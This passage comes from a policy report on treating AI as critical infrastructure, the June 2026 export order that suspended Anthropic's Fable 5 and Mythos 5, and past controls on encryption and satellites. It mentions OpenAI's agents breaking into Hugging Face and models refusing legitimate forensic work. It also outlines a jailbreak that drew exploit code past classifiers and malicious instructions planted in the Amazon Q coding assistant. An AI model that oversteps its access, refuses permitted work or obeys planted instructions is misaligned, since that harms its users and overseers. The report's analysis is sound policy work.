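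Failures can also start in the infrastructure that AI depends on. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, that the large transformers serving them can take months or years to replace, and that much of their traffic passes through a small number of exchange points. The buildings are also at risk, as Iran's attack on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 showed. The group also warns that losing 0.1% of data packets can stall a training run. This is a weaker argument for designation, because a stalled run delays the developer and costs it money, but patients and bank customers can still use existing models.

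The best example of spread through software is from July 2025, when an attacker slipped malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error stopped the code from running. But the attacker exploited the way Amazon distributed the software, not a flaw in the underlying model, and a popular program without AI could have spread the same kind of attack.

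The report is less convincing on how much damage an outage would do. Much of its evidence is about how many people use AI, such as a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used it several times a week or daily. An official who drafts letters with a chatbot can write them without one, whereas a bank that has replaced its fraud analysts with software may have no fallback. The statutory test depends on how many users are in the bank's position, and the government hasn't counted them. The GAO, the US government's audit office, found in 2024 that none of the lead agencies' first assessments of AI risk in their sectors measured both the likely harm and its probability.

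Two earlier candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy, failed to get critical infrastructure status in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate space sector made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unusual enough. Kelly and Maksimov reply that AI has no regulator equal to its risks and faces distinctive threats, such as the theft of weights and the poisoning of training data. The point about threats is fair, but they also stress that AI is part of every other sector, which is close to the reason officials gave for refusing space.

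The group wants the president to issue a memorandum that names an AI-specific lead agency, identifies the most important companies and brings the sector under the incident-reporting law. The report gives CISA much of the work on security standards but does not name it as the lead agency. Maksimov did name it in an interview with CyberScoop, citing its legal mission, its experience with eight sectors and its ability to coordinate across departments. The group also wants Congress to have CISA set up a task force that would audit data centres and work with companies on enforceable standards.

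### Overlap, rivalry and surveillance

Part of this proposed sector may fit inside the information technology and communications sectors, which CISA already leads. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that he expects frontier models to become critical infrastructure eventually, either in a new sector or through existing ones such as these. The American Security Project objects that data centres have no designation, so no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on them. Even if a cloud company formally belongs to the IT sector, the government may not be planning for the loss of its largest site.

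Closing that gap may not require a new sector. According to Hayden, the Department of Homeland Security's ANCHOR-CI programme, introduced in July 2026, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. The director could apparently add OpenAI or Anthropic this way without a presidential memorandum. Hayden predicts a turf war if the government tries to name a lead agency for AI security. The Commerce and Treasury departments have had larger roles in AI policy under Trump, and the main AI bills before Congress would put their new regulator in Commerce.

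Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's risk management centre, raised the more basic problem that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function, so telling AI companies to work like the others would settle little. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, goes further and calls the framework unfit for any task of AI regulation, because almost anything can already count as critical. This is a good argument against using the label as a substitute for AI law, but a weaker one against offering free threat intelligence to a company that foreign spies are trying to steal from.

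Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, argues that AI industry groups want critical infrastructure status so that companies and federal law enforcement can exchange more information about American citizens, and cites unnamed sources who say its main effect would be more surveillance of the industry's critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation fits this account poorly, since it wants binding rules for the companies. The status gives the police no new power to search or wiretap anyone, but it does create regular channels between companies and security officials, and what passes through them is largely out of public view.

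Officials have misused such channels before. In 2010 Pennsylvania's homeland security office paid a contractor for bulletins on threats to critical infrastructure. Some covered peaceful opponents of gas drilling, and the office passed these bulletins on to drilling companies. The governor apologised and ended the contract. Similar misuse could plausibly happen again in the current climate. IBTimes UK's *Secret Docs Reveal Trump Admin Zeroes in on Data Centers* described reports in May 2026 that federal agencies were monitoring critics of AI and data centres. The FBI replied that it investigates people who commit or intend violence. A designation could address much of this risk by allowing companies and agencies to share only information about attacks and technical weaknesses, and by barring reports on lawful protest.

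### CISA's own position

CISA, which would probably lead an AI sector, does not seem to want one. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, has said that communications networks and data centres are "probably critical" but that AI itself is generated from infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. He has been shifting the agency's focus from whole sectors to "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would do the most harm. Starks (2026) reported in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* that by November 2026 CISA had picked about 100 vital companies for talks on improving their security.

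Andersen also cares less than the campaigners about who leads. According to CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up*, he said in a March talk that whichever agency has the best relationship with a company should take charge. One of his projects does treat AI as a subject in its own right. Cybersecurity Dive reported plans for a centre where AI companies would share threat information and brief the government, the first such centre for a technology instead of a sector. When Andersen described it, a draft memo was still circulating among agencies and there was no date for creating the centre.

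CISA is also a weaker candidate than its legal mission suggests. It has lost roughly a third of its workforce under Trump and cut back its help to operators, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) reported that CISA had never replaced its chief AI officer and did not get initial access to Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, although other agencies did. In October, CISA began a year-long review of its services.

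The White House has set up a task force to protect Americans from AI's cyber risks, but CISA has had no visible part in it. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who say that without CISA the group could struggle to work with the companies that run power, water and other essential services. If the president named CISA as lead agency now, AI companies would deal with an agency that is short of staff and has little say in the government's main work on AI security.

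### Protecting the companies or regulating them

Supporters of designation tend to promise both protection and regulation. Justice, in *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, presents the status as a way to go beyond voluntary corporate measures. Under current American law, though, designation by presidential memorandum would mostly bring protection, in the form of intelligence, emergency help and meetings with officials. The firm duty would be to report incidents. Enforceable security standards would need an act of Congress, as they did for the grid, and Congress could pass one for AI developers without calling them critical infrastructure. Designating AI first carries some risk, because legislators may believe they have dealt with the problem. Legislation can still follow, as in Britain, which introduced its bill 14 months after its designation.

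Whether the critical part is the data centre or the model depends on the danger. If a drone hits a data centre and a hospital's software stops, rules for the building are appropriate, as Andersen's view implies. If a developer sends out a faulty update and thousands of customers' systems fail while every server keeps running, the rules have to cover the model and the service built on it. The law fits stolen weights least well. The 2001 definition requires "incapacity or destruction", but the model still works for its owner and customers after the theft, even if the thief now has a dangerous weapon. When a model itself does the damage, as in the break-in at Hugging Face, a scheme for defending AI companies from attackers is directed at the wrong party.

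Protection and regulation can also conflict. An infrastructure agency wants a service to stay up, while a safety regulator may need to shut it down. The US government has already had Anthropic restrict access to two models, and that would be much harder to do with a model that hospitals relied on. Grid engineers handle a similar problem by planning the system to survive the loss of any single major line or generator. The equivalent for AI would be to require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to keep working if they lose any one model. The EU has something close to this in finance, where banks have had to keep exit plans since January 2025 for the technology suppliers that support their important functions.

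## Export controls and the June 2026 order on two AI models

Export control law gave American officials a way to take AI models out of use, which critical infrastructure status would give them little power to do. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, the company switched both off for everyone worldwide. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, and no court decided whether it was lawful.

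### How an item becomes controlled

Two US departments keep separate export control lists. The State Department's US Munitions List covers weapons, other military equipment and related technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Commerce Control List under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). That list mainly covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Items can move from one list to the other, as encryption software and commercial satellites did. BIS's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) announced such a move for certain firearms technology and software, after the end of a court injunction that had delayed it since March 2020.

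Each entry on the Commerce list has a five-character classification number. In 3A090, the number for advanced AI chips, the 3 is the broad field (electronics) and the A is the type of item (equipment). An exporter looks up the number and the destination to find out whether it needs a licence. If it does, it applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Most unlisted commercial goods can go to most countries without a licence.

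Sharing knowledge can also count as exporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* covers shipments and transmissions out of the country. It also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. Foreign persons include anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The Commerce and State departments treat nationality differently, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. If an engineer was born in Russia and later became a Canadian citizen, Commerce treats a release to her as an export to Canada, while State treats it as an export to both Canada and Russia.

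BIS can also restrict an item because of who might use it, whether or not the item is on the list. It can announce the restriction publicly or send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter binds the company immediately, without a public rule or a comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a broader public rule. NVIDIA received one in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

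### The class for model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with easier terms for close allies, and created class 4E091 for the weights of AI models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The class excluded published weights and any model trained with less computation than the most powerful published one. The control would therefore have covered fewer models as open-weight developers caught up.

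Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Diffusion Rule applied to a model's weights and not to its use. A developer would have needed permission to send the weights to a data centre in many countries, but a customer in one of those countries who sent questions to a model on American servers would not have received the weights.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation". The administration did not formally rescind it until November 2026, so 4E091 was still in the regulations, unenforced, at the time of the Anthropic dispute. Commerce did not rely on 4E091. Doing so would have meant enforcing a rule it had publicly disowned,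 and the rule would have covered only people who could obtain the weights.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests. Anthropic set these to refuse many harmless security questions too, so that a user who got slightly past their limits would still be some way from anything dangerous.

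A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their models for up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no mandatory licensing. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had given officials a preview of the model before releasing it. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the order on the two models followed a 24-hour scramble.

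Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick told the company to apply for an individual licence before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever located. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction beyond the laws he cited. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026), the order also covered transfers between and within foreign countries and would last until Commerce sent another letter. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

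Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time. The order allowed access for an American in Ohio but not for a student from India living there, and the company could not tell them apart by internet address. It therefore disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running. It has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship.

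### What the jailbreak showed

The two sides gave very different accounts of what Amazon had found. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls.

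How much Anthropic's tests matter depends on the purpose of the control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches. The first restricts a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do. The second restricts any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models have the same ability. The tests are a strong defence under the first approach but irrelevant under the second, which is easier to administer but could cover nearly every frontier model.

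The tests came from Anthropic, which had the most to lose, and they did not fully answer the government's concern. Only the safeguards kept the general public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, so an official could reasonably take a small bypass as a sign that a larger one was possible. Testing the safeguards was the way to find out. Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did so and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, the worldwide shutdown looks disproportionate, but officials may have had other evidence. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says the government never raised this. Others suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. A federal judge found that step illegal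 in August, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

### How the controls ended

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because the government knew who would be using it. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

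On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

The withdrawal came with conditions. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who had represented an Anthropic customer against the government, lists three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick recorded: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and provided no right to a hearing or an appeal.

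### The government's best legal case

Lutnick cited two sources of authority: the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. The Act requires Commerce to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it allows interim controls, such as "informing a person that a license is required". Section 744.22(b), which dates from a January 2021 rule, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for any item under its jurisdiction if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Officials review these licence applications with a presumption of denial.

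Both provisions apply only if the company exports something. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three candidates for what that export might be. The clearest is the model's weights, since they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights never leave the developer's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees and hardly any customers.

The second candidate is the model's output. The EAR defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, and the Commerce list already includes some tools for breaking into computers. If a model explains to a foreign user how to build such a tool, the reply may be controlled technology. This argument doesn't depend on whether the model itself was transferred, because the reply clearly reaches the foreign user.

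Lutnick's order went further and covered the third candidate, all access to the running model. To justify that, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous replies from harmless ones, so only a complete stop was safe. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) finds the government's case persuasive, arguing that officials should stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits later. Worldwide scope also has a practical justification, since a ban limited to users in China would miss an intelligence officer who opened an account from Canada under a borrowed name.

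Distillation gives the government a further argument. A rival developer sends a model a large number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. The new model's weights adjust until it tends to answer as the first one did. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models this way. If enough replies can transfer a good part of what a model can do, selling replies begins to look like transferring the technology gradually.

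### The case against it

The main difficulty is the definition of "release". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.15*, a company releases technology when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or when the company and a foreign person exchange it in speech or writing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 statement that theoretical or potential access is not a release. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

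BIS had also taken this view of cloud software. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using a program remotely was not an export if the technology or source code was not transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the bureau had none. This is modest evidence, since Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

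The Harvard essay compares a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Giving a foreigner in the United States source code, the form that programmers write and read, can be a deemed export. The regulations expressly exclude object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source. The essay argues that a model's answers should likewise not count as a release just because they could be used for distillation.

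This comparison helps only for users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For a user in Toronto, the argument has to be simpler: the reply crossed the border and the model did not. Distillation may also be a more serious threat than reverse engineering, given that developers report rivals doing it on a large scale. But it takes a huge number of queries, so a limit on bulk querying would address it. The June order also blocked ordinary uses, such as a foreign accountant asking for help with a spreadsheet.

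Published material is exempt from the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published* covers technology and software available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example through subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy one. The Harvard essay considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic. On its own the argument is weak, because Anthropic keeps the weights secret and its terms forbid customers to use the answers to build competing models. Mythos 5 was also never open to the public. The argument is stronger as a reply to the government's theory that using Fable 5 releases its technology. If that theory is right, Anthropic had already released the technology to anyone with a subscription, which looks a lot like publishing it.

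The order's scope and procedure raise problems that are mostly unrelated to how AI works. Section 744.22 is about the military intelligence services of listed countries, yet the order applied to hospitals in Britain and law offices in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that section to require a licence for every foreign person.

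The 2018 act authorises interim controls on technology that the government has identified through a process set out in the same section. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, several departments take part in that process, which includes a public comment period. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and needed none, because "is informed" letters follow a different procedure from licence applications. That fairly describes how BIS normally handles such letters, but it does not explain how the government identified Fable 5 as an emerging technology under the act. This may be the weakest part of the government's case. Commerce could rely on section 744.22 alone, but it would then have to defend the order's worldwide scope under a rule about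 particular countries.

Other laws would not have worked much better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, can cover services, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the Act bars the government from controlling "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use 0Y521, a holding category on the Commerce list for sensitive items that BIS has not yet classified. BIS would then have to publish technical criteria that every developer could check its models against.

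On the arguments made so far, the government can probably control exports of weights and has a reasonable claim over some dangerous outputs. Its claim over all use of a hosted model is doubtful.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company with staff in Canada, sued in the federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the order cancelled. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) summarises the complaint, which relied on the company's contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the export control and emergency powers statutes. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials. The 2018 act exempts Commerce's export decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so a plaintiff generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers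 or violated the Constitution.

Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on these arguments. Anthropic never challenged the order in court. HSF Kramer concludes that negotiating with the government may get a company a faster and better result than suing. That is probably right for a company losing customers every day, but if companies negotiate, a judge may never review the government's broadest claims. The next developer to receive such a letter will have to comply within hours or risk criminal penalties under a legal theory that no court has ruled on.

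### Questions from Congress

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on June 18. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they asked twelve questions, including whether Commerce had followed the process in the 2018 act, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the controls.

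At his July hearing, which S&P Global (2026) reported, Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. He credited CAISI with that kind of assessment. Asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. A developer can still refuse a review before release, but it now has good reason to fear that BIS might use those tools afterwards.

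On August 3, five Democratic senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" in a letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They asked which laws officials would use in future and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also wanted affected companies to have notice, a chance to present technical evidence and a way to appeal, and urged the administration to work with Congress on a statute.

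The senators argued that sudden restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They cited one Chinese laboratory's share price, which roughly doubled after the June order, but this reflects investors' expectations and is weak evidence that customers switched. The senators also pointed out that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. American models had refused to help with the forensic work, so the case is stronger evidence against overcautious safeguards than against export controls. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* bases the same worry on earlier controls, under which foreign buyers turned to other suppliers even when those suppliers' products were worse.

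### The November 2026 rule

Commerce's next major AI export rule, on chips, took effect on November 19, 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant amount as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An NVIDIA H100 scores just under 16,000, so about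 760 of them would reach the threshold.

This rule has a much firmer legal basis for controlling remote access than the June order. It requires a licence for the chips, which someone has to ship or transfer, rather than treating the use of a distant computer as an export. Whether a licence is needed depends on who will use the chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule is also public, and anyone can comment on it until January 19, 2027.

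The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and notes that the government never enforced it. The rescission also removed Class 4E091, so the Commerce list no longer has an entry for model weights. The new rule does not address foreigners' access to hosted models. BIS can still send a developer a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, and it has published no criteria for doing so.

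## What happened when encryption and satellites were controlled as weapons

Long before the June 2026 order, the US government restricted several commercial technologies because foreign armies and spies could use them. The controls on encryption software, communications satellites and imaging satellites are the best documented, but people still disagree about what they achieved. Much of the disagreement is about foreign availability, the export-control term for whether a buyer can get an equivalent product from another country.

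### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number, the key, so that only someone who has the key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department controlled most strong encryption under Category XIII of the US Munitions List. Companies could readily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. An attacker with no cleverer method has to try the keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles the work:

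number of possible keys = 2^(key length in bits)

A computer that tests a billion keys a second can try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes and every 56-bit key in a little over two years. It would need about 10^22 years to try every 128-bit key, the length that American customers could already buy. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

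President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list by executive order in November 1996. Companies could then export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a system that lets the authorities obtain a copy of the key. According to FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle*, stronger products needed key recovery before they could be exported. Foreign customers had reason to avoid products whose keys the authorities could obtain.

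The government gave way in stages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In 1998 it relaxed controls on 56-bit products generally, and on stronger ones for buyers such as insurance companies and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms. Under rules issued in January 2000, companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, except in countries the US linked to terrorism.

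Clinton's 1996 order excused officials from considering whether comparable products were available abroad, on the grounds that exports could do harm even if they were. The Commerce Department also argued that few countries could make highly sophisticated encryption, and that those countries generally shared American interests. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers.

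Although Commerce was wrong about supply, the controls probably kept strong encryption from many ordinary foreign users for several years. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or operating system, and American companies made the most popular browsers and operating systems. The controls probably did little to stop a government or a criminal who went looking for strong encryption. Outsiders can't judge how much intelligence the United States gained in the meantime, because the evidence is secret.

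### Bernstein and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. The rules controlled source code on a disk or online but not the same code in a printed book. In 1997 supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, used this gap to ship its code abroad as books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into computers.

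Bernstein won in the trial court and again on appeal in May 1999. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges held that the rules unconstitutionally required permission to publish. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion with too few safeguards. Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) points out that the court did not say all software is speech.

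The case did not settle the matter, though people often cite it as if it did. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then loosened the rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without a rehearing. Bernstein's challenge to the new rules failed in 2003. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code. That decision still stands, but the court did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

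### Export-grade ciphers in 2015

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on a cipher. In the 40-bit era of the 1990s, programmers gave both sides weak "export-grade" options so that American servers could connect with the browsers that foreigners were allowed to have. There was no legal reason for these options after 2000, but many servers kept accepting them.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could change the browser's opening message into a request for export-grade encryption. The server then replied with a weak 512-bit public key (public keys need far more bits than the secret keys above for the same strength). Because of a bug, several major browsers accepted this key, which they had not requested. The attacker could break the key in under 12 hours with about $100 of rented computing and read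 the traffic. Many servers used the same key for days, so breaking it once exposed many connections. More than a third of sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the National Security Agency's public website.

Two months later, researchers described Logjam, an attack that used export-grade options in another method of agreeing on keys and affected about 8% of the million most popular web domains. Browser bugs and careless administrators were partly to blame for FREAK, but the bugs were dangerous only because the weak option existed. The export rule was meant to weaken foreigners' security, but 15 years after the government dropped it, it was making Americans less secure.

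### Communications satellites and the 1999 transfer

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying the American-built satellite Intelsat 708 crashed. That year the Clinton administration moved commercial communications satellites from the munitions list to the Commerce list. Engineers from two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, meanwhile helped Chinese engineers review the crash without a licence to do so. The Pentagon concluded that the engineers from Loral and Hughes had very likely led China to the true cause of the failure, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). Congress feared that this advice about rockets would also improve Chinese missiles, and passed a law that returned the satellites to the munitions list on March 15, 1999.

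Manufacturers now needed State Department approval at nearly every stage of a foreign sale, from marketing to repairs, and a government monitor attended many of their meetings with foreign customers. The department denied fewer than 1% of licence applications between 2003 and 2006, but the average wait for permission to provide technical help grew to more than three months. In Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008), an executive at Com Dev, a Canadian supplier, called the delays "unacceptable" and said his company had cut its dependence on American parts. From 2002 the French company Alcatel, and later its successor Thales Alenia Space, sold satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they had no parts controlled by the American arms regulations. Customers could launch them on cheap Chinese rockets without American approval.

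### How much of the market the controls cost

Industry groups blamed the controls for a fall in the American share of the market. The Air Force laboratory's study documented the fall with data from several sources, including a survey of 202 companies. *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues, 2008) examined the large communications satellites that circle the Earth once a day in high orbits. The two studies give different figures because they count different things.

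| Measure of US share | Before | 1999–2001 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all satellites (Air Force Research Laboratory) | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% (2002–06) |
| All commercial communications satellites launched (Air Force Research Laboratory) | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% (2002–06) |
| Large communications satellites launched (Air Force Research Laboratory) | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% (2002–06) |
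| Market for large communications satellites (Van Atta and colleagues) | 68% (1995–99) | – | 58% (2000–06) |

The fall is about 20 percentage points on the broad measures but only 10 for large communications satellites. Part of the difference comes from two American networks of small satellites, Iridium and Globalstar, whose launches raised the earlier figures. The market is also so small that a few orders can greatly change a year's result. Van Atta and colleagues put the American share of revenue at 37% in 2005 and 75% in 2006.

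The satellite market also changed at about the same time. European manufacturers had entered it aggressively in the mid-1990s, and newer satellites lasted longer, so operators needed fewer of them. The dot-com crash then bankrupted several American customers. Van Atta and colleagues found only one major buyer, Telesat of Canada, that permanently stopped buying from American manufacturers after 1999. Arabsat blamed the controls for its decision not to buy American satellites, but it had never bought one.

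*The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) attributes much of the early fall in the American share to satellites ordered before the rules changed, because manufacturers' revenue appears in the statistics in the year of launch, often three or more years after the order. By 2013, with the controls still in force, the American share had climbed back to 69%. Thales had by then given up its ITAR-free line, whose best-selling model turned out to contain controlled American parts that suppliers had shipped without licences.

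The strongest evidence of harm is the laboratory's survey, in which companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales over four years. Hoffner calculates that this was about 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1% of its total revenue. The companies wanted looser rules and had reason to estimate high, but the delays they complained of were real. American firms probably lost some sales because of the controls, especially of satellites meant to launch on Chinese rockets, but the controls probably didn't cause most of the fall in market share.

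The case that the controls did much for security is even weaker. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) reported that in 2011 the Pentagon approved, without adding conditions, 95.7% of 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. Where foreign suppliers sold the same items, the departments saw "no benefit" in controls stricter than those of other countries. But they wanted to keep strict control over help with launches and crash investigations, because a foreign manufacturer can learn more from an experienced engineer's advice than from taking a satellite apart.

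In January 2013 Congress gave the president back the power to move satellites between export control lists, and most commercial ones returned to the Commerce list in November 2014, but restrictions on China remained. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014), a European satellite with even one controlled American part still needs an American licence to go to China, and officials will almost certainly refuse it.

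### Licences for imaging satellites

A 1992 law requires private companies to hold a US licence to photograph the Earth from orbit. Since 2020, the licence conditions have depended directly on what competitors already sell. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) sorts satellites into three tiers.

| Tier | Who already sells equivalent images | Main extra conditions |
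|---|---|---|
| 1 | A supplier without a US licence, such as a foreign company | None |
| 2 | Only companies with US licences | Obey temporary limits in a crisis |
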